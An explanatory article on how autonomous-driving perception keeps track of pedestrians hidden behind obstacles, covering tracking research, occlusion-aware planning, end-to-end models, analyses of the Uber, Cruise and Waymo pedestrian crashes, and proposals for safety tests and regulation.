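Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s passes behind a parked van and is out of sight for two seconds. A car is approaching at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. When the person disappears, the tracker's estimate of position has a typical error of 0.2 m, and its estimate of speed has a typical error of 0.3 m/s. If these errors are independent and the person's speed doesn't change, the position error after *t* seconds is:

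error = √[0.2² + (0.3 × *t*)²]

| Time hidden | Pedestrian has walked | Car has travelled | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.7 m | 6.9 m | 0.25 m |
| 1 s | 1.4 m | 13.9 m | 0.36 m |
| 2 s | 2.8 m | 27.8 m | 0.63 m |

After two seconds, the prediction is still good enough to help determine whether the car should slow down. But a tracker that runs at 10 frames a second and deletes tracks after five missed frames has no record of the person after half a second, so the car covers the next 21 metres as if nobody were behind the van.

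When the person reappears, the tracker has to start a new track. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017), an extension of SORT, treats a new track as tentative for its first three frames. At 10 frames a second, the car travels another 4 metres in that time.

There are good reasons to delete tracks. The original detection may have been false, and a car that keeps the track may brake when nobody is there. The person may also have stopped walking. If they stopped as soon as the van hid them, the prediction would be 2.8 metres off after two seconds, more than four times the error in the table. The prediction relies on inertia as well as continuity. Continuity alone implies only that the person is somewhere they could have walked to since they disappeared.

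### Keeping hidden road users on the list

*Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how often trackers give a vehicle a new identity because they deleted its track too early. Most trackers at the time deleted a track after fewer than five missed frames. On driving data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, one widely used tracker mistakenly gave vehicles a new identity 2,891 times, and early deletion caused 2,890 of these mistakes. *SimpleTrack* (2021) also found early deletion to be the main cause of these mistakes. It keeps a track if the detector gives even a low-confidence box for the object, which helps when the object is partly visible but not when the detector misses it completely.

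Wang and colleagues' tracker never deleted a track. It kept predicting each hidden object's position by assuming the object moved at constant speed, and the 2,891 mistakes fell to 114. For pedestrians, the rate of identity errors was 0.18%, compared with 0.85% for a similar tracker that deleted tracks after two missed frames. They also used solidity by discarding detections that overlapped others, and a stricter limit on overlap reduced identity errors for vehicles from 0.15% to 0.01%. They could not test very long occlusions or dense crowds with the available data.

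However, their tracker outputs only the objects it has matched in the current frame. It keeps the hidden pedestrian's track so that it can assign the right identity later, but it doesn't pass that track to the car's path planner. Leaving hidden tracks out of the output avoids false alarms on the benchmark. For safety, the planner would need those tracks too, along with their uncertainty.

A tracker can also learn to follow hidden objects. *Learning to Track with Object Permanence* (Tokmakov, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced PermaTrack, a network whose memory carries information from all earlier frames. Real driving videos seldom have labels for hidden objects, so the researchers trained PermaTrack partly on simulated streets, where the simulator records every object's position. The training labels included a hidden object only if it had first been visible for two frames, long enough to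 estimate its speed.

In one simulated scene, a woman walks behind a bus stop and stops there. A network cannot detect that she has stopped while she is hidden, so Tokmakov and colleagues trained PermaTrack on positions calculated by assuming constant speed, instead of the true positions of hidden objects. This raised the tracking score for people from 60.6 to 63.0 out of 100. PermaTrack therefore learned to predict that a person who walks out of view, as the woman did, will keep walking.

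On real street videos from the KITTI collection, PermaTrack scored 56.3 for people. CenterTrack, the tracker it builds on, scored 39.4, or 51.6 when also trained on the simulated videos. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra training data, and the rest from PermaTrack's memory and its training on hidden objects. Like the tracker that never deletes, PermaTrack outputs only the objects it classifies as visible.

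Learned trackers can also make the opposite of the mistake in the bus-stop example. Paudel and colleagues show cases in which iSEE's predicted position for a hidden object moved while the object stood still, and others in which the predicted position stayed still while the object moved. iSEE also lost track of hidden cars in some KITTI videos.

### Memory for places

Another approach is to store information about places instead of a list of objects. An occupancy grid divides the area around the car into cells, seen from above, and records what is in each one. In *Tesla AI Day 2021*, pharath's unofficial transcript of a company event, Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's Autopilot vision team, describes a learned version of such a memory. Tesla's engineers had first written a program by hand to combine kerb detections from different cameras over time. Its many settings were very hard to tune,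 so they decided to have a neural network learn the task.

The network that Karpathy described saves features in two queues. One adds an entry about every 27 milliseconds, so that the network can still use its earlier view of another vehicle that is now out of sight. The other adds an entry each time the car travels a fixed distance. Without this second queue, the network could lose the features of lane markings that the car passed before a long wait at a red light.

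Another part of the network stores features in a grid and updates only the cells near the car. If a passing vehicle blocks the view of some cells, the network can leave their contents unchanged. In Tesla's demonstration, a car drove in front of two others. The single-frame network lost the hidden cars, while the version with memory kept track of them. Karpathy gave no figures for how often this works or how long the stored features last.

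Leaving a cell unchanged works well for lane markings and parked cars. But a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a one-metre cell in about 0.7 seconds, so the network also has to learn to move the record from cell to cell. After extra training, one version of V-JEPA 2 made the same error of not updating position, leaving hidden balls where they had last been visible.

### Road users the car has never seen

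A driving system cannot remember a person it has never seen, such as someone who was already behind a van when the van came into view. Braking when the person appears may be too late. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a collision in which the car detected a pedestrian as they emerged from behind a stopped vehicle and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, but still hit them. A planner can instead work out where an unseen person could be and choose a speed that allows for someone being there.

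One method, reachability analysis, calculates every position that a hidden road user could have reached, even when the system doesn't know whether anyone is there. It relies on continuity, the principle that objects move along unbroken paths. Suppose nobody walks faster than 2 m/s, and the sensors showed one second ago that the space behind a van was empty. Anyone there now must have entered from the edge of the hidden space and can be at most 2 metres inside it.

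To guarantee that it can stop before the van, the car needs a speed *v* that satisfies:

(reaction time × *v*) + *v*² ÷ (2 × braking rate) ≤ distance to the van

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a braking rate of 6 m/s², the limit is about 39 km/h at 15 metres from the van and 19 km/h at 5 metres. A car that followed this rule at every parked van would have to drive very slowly through much of a city.

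Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, reduce this excess caution by planning for what the car will see next. Their planner considers both what happens if someone comes into view and what happens if no one does, so the car can keep moving as long as it still has a safe response. They guarantee that the car avoids collisions with possible hidden road users, and demonstrate the method in one simulated scenario. Such a guarantee holds only if people move within the planner's assumed limits, so it does not cover a person who runs faster than those limits allow.

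Calculating every possibility can also take too long. Planners that use game theory or track the probability of every hidden state are computationally intractable for large problems, according to *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The paper's method plans around "phantom vehicles", which represent vehicles that might come out of a hidden area.

In a patent owned by Waymo, Iglesias (2022) describes a similar idea for pedestrian crossings. The program divides a crossing into segments, generates possible hidden pedestrians and gives each one a speed. It then moves them along the crossing and compares their positions with the segments the sensors can see, according to the patent application's abstract, reproduced in longform.social's *Detecting Potentially Occluded Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). The patent doesn't show that Waymo's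 cars use this method.

Other road users' behaviour can also reveal a hidden person. *ReasonNet* (2023) gives the example of a driver who sees another vehicle brake abruptly and infers that a pedestrian may be in front of it. The paper's network learns from interactions between road users so it can make similar inferences.

### Forecasting where people want to go

That inference works only if drivers have reasons for braking. Forecasting programs also use visible road users' goals to predict where they will go. In an example from Waymo (2019), the software predicts that a cyclist will leave the bike lane because a parked trailer is in the way. A forecast based on constant speed would show the cyclist riding into the trailer.

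At Tesla's 2021 event, Ashok Elluswamy, who led the planning team, said the car runs its own planner for every relevant road user. On a narrow street, for instance, the planner produced one future in which an oncoming driver gave way and another in which the driver kept coming. The program revised its choice between the two as the oncoming car moved. This approach resembles the inverse planning used on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark.

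A pedestrian's goal might be to cross the road or to wait at the kerb. Suppose someone is 1.4 metres from the kerb, walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, when they disappear behind the van. After two seconds, they are either 1.4 metres into the road or standing at the kerb. The average of the two positions is 0.7 metres into the road, which is wrong in both cases. A forecast therefore has to keep the possibilities separate, especially while the car can't see which one is happening.

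### What end-to-end training does to the list

An end-to-end driving system is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path. Some of these networks still represent each road user separately. In *BeyondSight*, Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from one of them, SparseDrive. They found that about 30% of road users in nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives, are completely hidden from the car's laser and radar sensors at any given moment. The standard labels leave these road users out, and the standard test counts a prediction of one as a false alarm, which encourages networks to drop a pedestrian who goes behind a van.

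Papais and colleagues filled in the missing positions, mostly by interpolating between the times when a road user was visible. They then added a component that updates each road user's record by prediction, without using the current images, and another that combines this prediction with what the cameras show. The detection scores below run from 0 to 1. The test allows a larger position error the longer a road user has been hidden.

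| | SparseDrive | BeyondSight |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, visible road users | 0.415 | 0.421 |
| Detection, hidden road users | 0 | 0.249 |
| Average error of the planned path | 0.61 m | 0.54 m |
| Planned paths that hit something | 0.08% | 0.07% |

Both the new labels and the new components were necessary. The score for hidden road users stayed at zero when the new components were used with the standard labels, and SparseDrive scored only 0.021 with the new labels but without the new components.

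Papais and colleagues also selected 600 moments when a hidden road user was about to come near the car's path. BeyondSight's collision rate on these was 0.08, about half SparseDrive's 0.163. If these figures are percentages, as elsewhere in the paper, the difference is at most a handful of predicted collisions. The reduction in path error, from 0.64 to 0.56 metres, is better evidence of improvement. However, these were open-loop tests, in which the network plans from recorded drives but never controls the car.

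BeyondSight can keep a record of a hidden road user for too long or let the recorded position drift. Its labels don't cover sudden stops or turns behind an obstacle, so it has the same weakness as PermaTrack when a hidden person stops walking.

Other end-to-end systems have a more general memory. *MomADv2* (2026) reports that adding a memory that selects which past information to use reduced an end-to-end planner's collision rate on nuScenes by about a sixth. A less selective memory reduced it by only about 3%. These figures cover all kinds of driving, so they don't show how much memory helps with hidden pedestrians.

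*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) describes a system that writes its memory in words. In one example, a sign hides a pedestrian at a crossing, but a note from 1.2 seconds earlier records that the person was crossing the road. Engineers can read these notes, which makes errors easier to find. However, the note in the example gives no exact position or speed.

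### Testing a pedestrian who steps out

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested driving systems that have no separate component for unseen people. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive build on multimodal language models and output a path for the car. LAW is a planner with a learned world model. The researchers reconstructed real streets in 3D, then added a vehicle and a pedestrian who comes out from behind it 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision would occur. A matching control scene had the vehicle but no pedestrian.

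Each system trained for five rounds on examples from a rule-based driver, with more examples of the situations where the system had failed most often. The table gives results for 200 new pairs of scenes.

| System | Planned paths that avoid the pedestrian | Brakes harder once the pedestrian appears | Progress when nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before | 26.1% | 9.0% | 75.1% |
| AutoVLA, after | 57.9% | 11.5% | 91.4% |
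| ReCogDrive, before | 39.0% | 4.5% | 88.4% |
| ReCogDrive, after | 76.5% | 18.5% | 73.3% |
| LAW, before | 96.7% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| LAW, after | 79.1% | 55.0% | 87.2% |

AutoVLA and ReCogDrive avoided more collisions mainly because they slowed down before they reached the vehicle, but they still seldom braked harder when the pedestrian appeared. The rule-based driver had slowed for the vehicle in both kinds of scene, so the networks could have learned to slow down near such vehicles without representing a person who might be behind them. This is useful, but it may not carry over to other obstructions, such as a hedge or a bus stop.

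The control scenes matter because a system can avoid pedestrians by hardly moving. In its first result, LAW avoided nearly every pedestrian this way, and it hardly moved even when the road was clear. The researchers had adapted it from six cameras to three, which may have contributed. When they trained ReCogDrive without control scenes, it avoided the pedestrian in 94.4% of cases, but its progress on clear roads fell to 22.4%.

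Results also changed when the plans controlled the car. In closed-loop simulation, where each action affects what the system sees next, the first kind of training raised AutoVLA's pedestrian collision rate from 36% to 75%. Two rounds of closed-loop training then reduced it to 12%. In tests with a real car and a pedestrian dummy, the original ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five trials, the version with only the first kind of training in four, and the version with added closed-loop training in two, although this last version had done best in the simulator. Five trials per version are too few to rank them, but they show that success in simulation may not carry over to the road.

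### Explicit objects alongside learned world models

Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end, with training signals passing through the whole model, but that also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows one component that outputs objects and another that outputs predictions about other road users and the car's own actions. Engineers can check the separate object output to see whether it still includes a hidden pedestrian, though having this output doesn't guarantee that the network will keep the person there.

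In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo competes with companies that take that approach, so his view is not neutral.

A learned world model can also affect driving without running in the car. Waymo (2026) describes one that generates camera images and laser scans for simulated drives. Object permanence matters in these simulations too. If pedestrians often disappeared for good behind vans, a driving network trained on those scenes could learn that people who go behind vans do not reappear.

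## Crashes in which a car's perception lost or misread a person

A driving system can lose track of a pedestrian who is in full view. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk.

### Tempe: each new label erased the path

The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency. It was travelling at about 44 mph, and nothing blocked its view of Herzberg. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

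The table gives the record from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Did the system use earlier positions? | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none yet | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | no | stays still |
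| 4.2 | vehicle | no | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | yes | travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | not after a change | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | no | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | yes | travels along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | no | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | no | in the car's lane |

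The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for objects with its label. Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time, but whenever her label changed, the system ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the system predicted that she would follow her lane, the typical goal for a vehicle or bicycle.

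The system never labelled her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian.

These errors left the car too little time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have been just early enough, but the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

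The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms could cause violent and needless manoeuvres. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her. By the end of the delay, it could no longer avoid the collision, and it was designed not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

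Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's driving system was on, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

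The crash happened partly because Uber's system lacked expectations about both objects and agents. It used an unstable label to judge whether it was still tracking the same object, whereas four-month-olds use common movement. It also made no allowance for a person wanting to cross in the middle of a block. But both failures came from design rules, so the crash is weak evidence about what trained networks fail to learn. Braking without delay, the Volvo's own system, or an attentive operator might also have prevented the death or reduced the force of the impact.

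After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It also phased out the braking delay. Uber told the NTSB that it estimated the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

### San Francisco: a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the car's behaviour. It published the investigation with much of the technical analysis redacted (Cruise, 2024). Smith (2024) points out that General Motors was also the law firm's client, and that the investigation does not describe General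 Motors' internal discussions.

The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for about 30 seconds when she stepped into the crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her. Before the impact, the paths the Cruise car predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But its software checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other, so it made no use of Spelke's principle of contact.

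The Nissan threw the woman into the Cruise car's lane. Within a second of the first collision, the Cruise car was tracking her only intermittently. It sent a braking command because it detected something in the space ahead, but it did so only 0.25 seconds before hitting her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) calls this behaviour consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby.

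It is unclear whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that it would have avoided her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. But Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before that, which would have given the car more time to brake. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

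The second movement had clearer causes:

1. Just before impact, the woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors could see little of her except one raised leg.
2. The collision detector relied on the latest tracking data, which wrongly placed her beside the car. It therefore recorded a side impact.
3. After a side impact, the software told the car to pull over into the outermost lane. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.
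4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position.
5. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman underneath.

A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. The car reached 7.7 mph and stopped only after its software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

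The car needed an accurate record of where the woman was. An adult who sees someone fall in front of a car and not reappear assumes that the person is still there. A correct label would not have kept the car still. Exponent notes that the software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The sensors' blind area, the map error and the rule for side impacts also contributed. A more cautious rule, such as keeping the car still after every collision until a person had checked, could have protected her without any record of her position.

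Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company said its updated software would have kept the car stationary in this case, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

### Hidden children and stopped school buses

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a more recent crash, near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old got out of a car stopped in a queue and quickly crossed the road, passing between that car and the large SUV stopped in front of it. A driverless Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

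Waymo says the car detected her as she emerged and slowed to under 6 mph, an account that Autonomous Vehicle International also reported. If that is right, the system did not lose an object it had been tracking. The important question is how fast the car should have been going before she appeared.

A small difference in speed could have mattered. Under constant braking, the distance a car travels depends on the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. The starting speed from which the car could have stopped completely in the same distance is therefore:

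√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

A car that started braking at the same point from 16 mph would have stopped just before reaching her. This estimate is rough because braking takes time to build up. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet away.

NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car drove with appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children nearby. If the car was at fault, it most likely lacked an expectation about agents, that children hidden from view may run out, or had a speed rule that did not allow for this. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings in March 2026.

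Waymo's cars have also passed school buses that had stopped for children. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after Waymo had issued a recall to correct the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said its corrected software was fully in use, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix...*.

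Drivers must by law stop for these buses whether or not they can see a child, so a car that obeys the law protects hidden children without having to represent them. A car that passes a bus may have misread the bus's signals or applied the wrong rule, so these incidents are not clear evidence that the system lacks an expectation about hidden people.

Some other recent recalls concerned lane changes, merging or construction zones rather than people going out of view. NHTSA investigated Avride after 16 crashes, some with stopped vehicles or with stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The recall that followed covered 223 vehicles whose software could change lanes or merge without giving way, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past closure signs into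 construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

### Does missing core knowledge make perception unsafe?

Training data cannot cover everything that happens on a road. People deal with unfamiliar events partly by relying on general expectations, for example that someone who has fallen in front of a car is still there. A network that has learned narrower regularities may fail when those no longer apply. ToMnet-G, for instance, predicted that animated agents would go through walls when its training had left out that type of trial. On this argument, a car without general expectations will be least reliable in the unusual situations where people most need it to work.

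The San Francisco crash fits this argument fairly well. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The Tempe crash doesn't fit, because people crossing in the middle of a block were not rare. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally met people crossing this way. The developers had trained operators to deal with this but had not designed the software to account for it.

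Driving systems combine several kinds of sensor with explicit trackers and detailed maps, rather than relying on a single video network. This makes them less likely to miss someone, but it did not prevent either crash. Uber's car had a laser scanner, eight radars and 11 cameras, with no recorded sensor failure. Cruise's car had a camera image of the woman's legs, and its map helped cause the second movement. In both cases, some of the errors were in the explicit parts of the system. The advantage of those parts is that engineers could find the errors and correct them.

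The other reply is that crash rates matter more than whether a car understands objects. In a 2025 journal article, researchers at Waymo reported that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than a human benchmark over 56.7 million miles. If that figure is accurate, any gaps in the system's expectations cause far fewer injuries than human error does. But the researchers are not independent, and an average over all driving can hide poor performance in unusual situations.

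Small totals are even less informative. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One injury in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian. That record did not show how the system would respond to someone crossing in the middle of a block.

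Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. Waymo's recall filing on school buses, for example, reported no collisions. Missing expectations can contribute to serious crashes, but measuring them does not show how often a complete system will crash. A low crash rate also does not show that a system has these expectations.

### What a safety test should contain

Matched scenes would help distinguish these possibilities. In one pair, a pedestrian walks behind a parked van. In the first scene, they stay hidden until they step out in front of the car. In the second, they come out on the pavement side and walk away before the car arrives. By then, the van looks the same in both. The car should slow more in the first scene, and should pass only if it responds correctly to both, because a car that brakes for every van would otherwise appear to remember the pedestrian.

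A second pair could test for the fault in Tempe. Someone crosses the road at the same speed in both scenes, but pushes a bicycle in only one. The system should predict much the same path in both, even if its label for the person keeps changing. Another pair could test for the fault in San Francisco. A dummy falls in front of the car in both scenes, but ends up underneath in one and rolls clear in the other. The car should stay still in the first scene, even if its sensors can no longer detect the dummy.

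The time for which a person is hidden should depend on the car's stopping distance. If someone appears after the car has passed the last point at which it could stop, seeing them is no longer enough. The car has to have slowed while they were hidden. At constant speed, the time between that point and the crossing is:

time = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a braking rate of 6 m/s² and a walking speed of 1.4 m/s.

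| Car's speed | Stopping distance | Shortest useful hiding time | Distance walked while hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 1.2 s | 1.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 1.7 s | 2.3 m |
| 70 km/h | 41 m | 2.1 s | 3.0 m |
| 100 km/h | 78 m | 2.8 s | 3.9 m |

A tracker that deletes a hidden person after half a second would fail at every speed in the table. A system that relied on V-JEPA 2's predictions, which lost a moving ball within about 0.3 seconds, would also fail at every speed. The required times are longer on wet roads. The test should also include people who stop or turn back while hidden.

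The car's behaviour alone doesn't show why it passed the test. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, for example, improved mainly by slowing down near any vehicle that might hide someone. Testers should also check whether the system keeps a record of the hidden person, how far the person's estimated position drifts, and whether the path planner receives that record. In an end-to-end network, they could use a probe to look for the record, then change the relevant features to see whether the planned path changes.

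### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing in a vehicle has broken, and calls their causes functional insufficiencies. Both crashes fit this description, since investigators found no sensor failure in Tempe and no hardware or software fault in San Francisco. Developers following the standard look for conditions that could trigger such hazards, and a person going out of view is an obvious candidate. But the standard describes a process and lets developers choose the scenes and pass marks, so it does not require matched pairs, particular hiding times or checks on what a system remembers.

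Consumer crash tests are more specific, but they measure what the car does. The European New Car Assessment Programme found that a 2017 Volvo with the same generation of safety technology as the Tempe car could travel at up to 60 km/h and still avoid an adult crossing its path. This is useful evidence about braking, but it doesn't show whether the system would remember an adult who had walked behind something.

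In 2019, the NTSB found that the US had no federal safety standards for automated driving systems and that developers' safety self-assessments were voluntary. It recommended requiring self-assessments from companies testing on public roads. For the Cruise and Waymo crashes, NHTSA used a different form of oversight, in which companies report crashes and the agency then investigates or oversees a recall.

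The NTSB could reconstruct how the labels changed in the Tempe crash only because Uber handed over its system's records, including the predicted paths. Regulators could ask for the same kind of records from test-track trials before a system drives on public roads.
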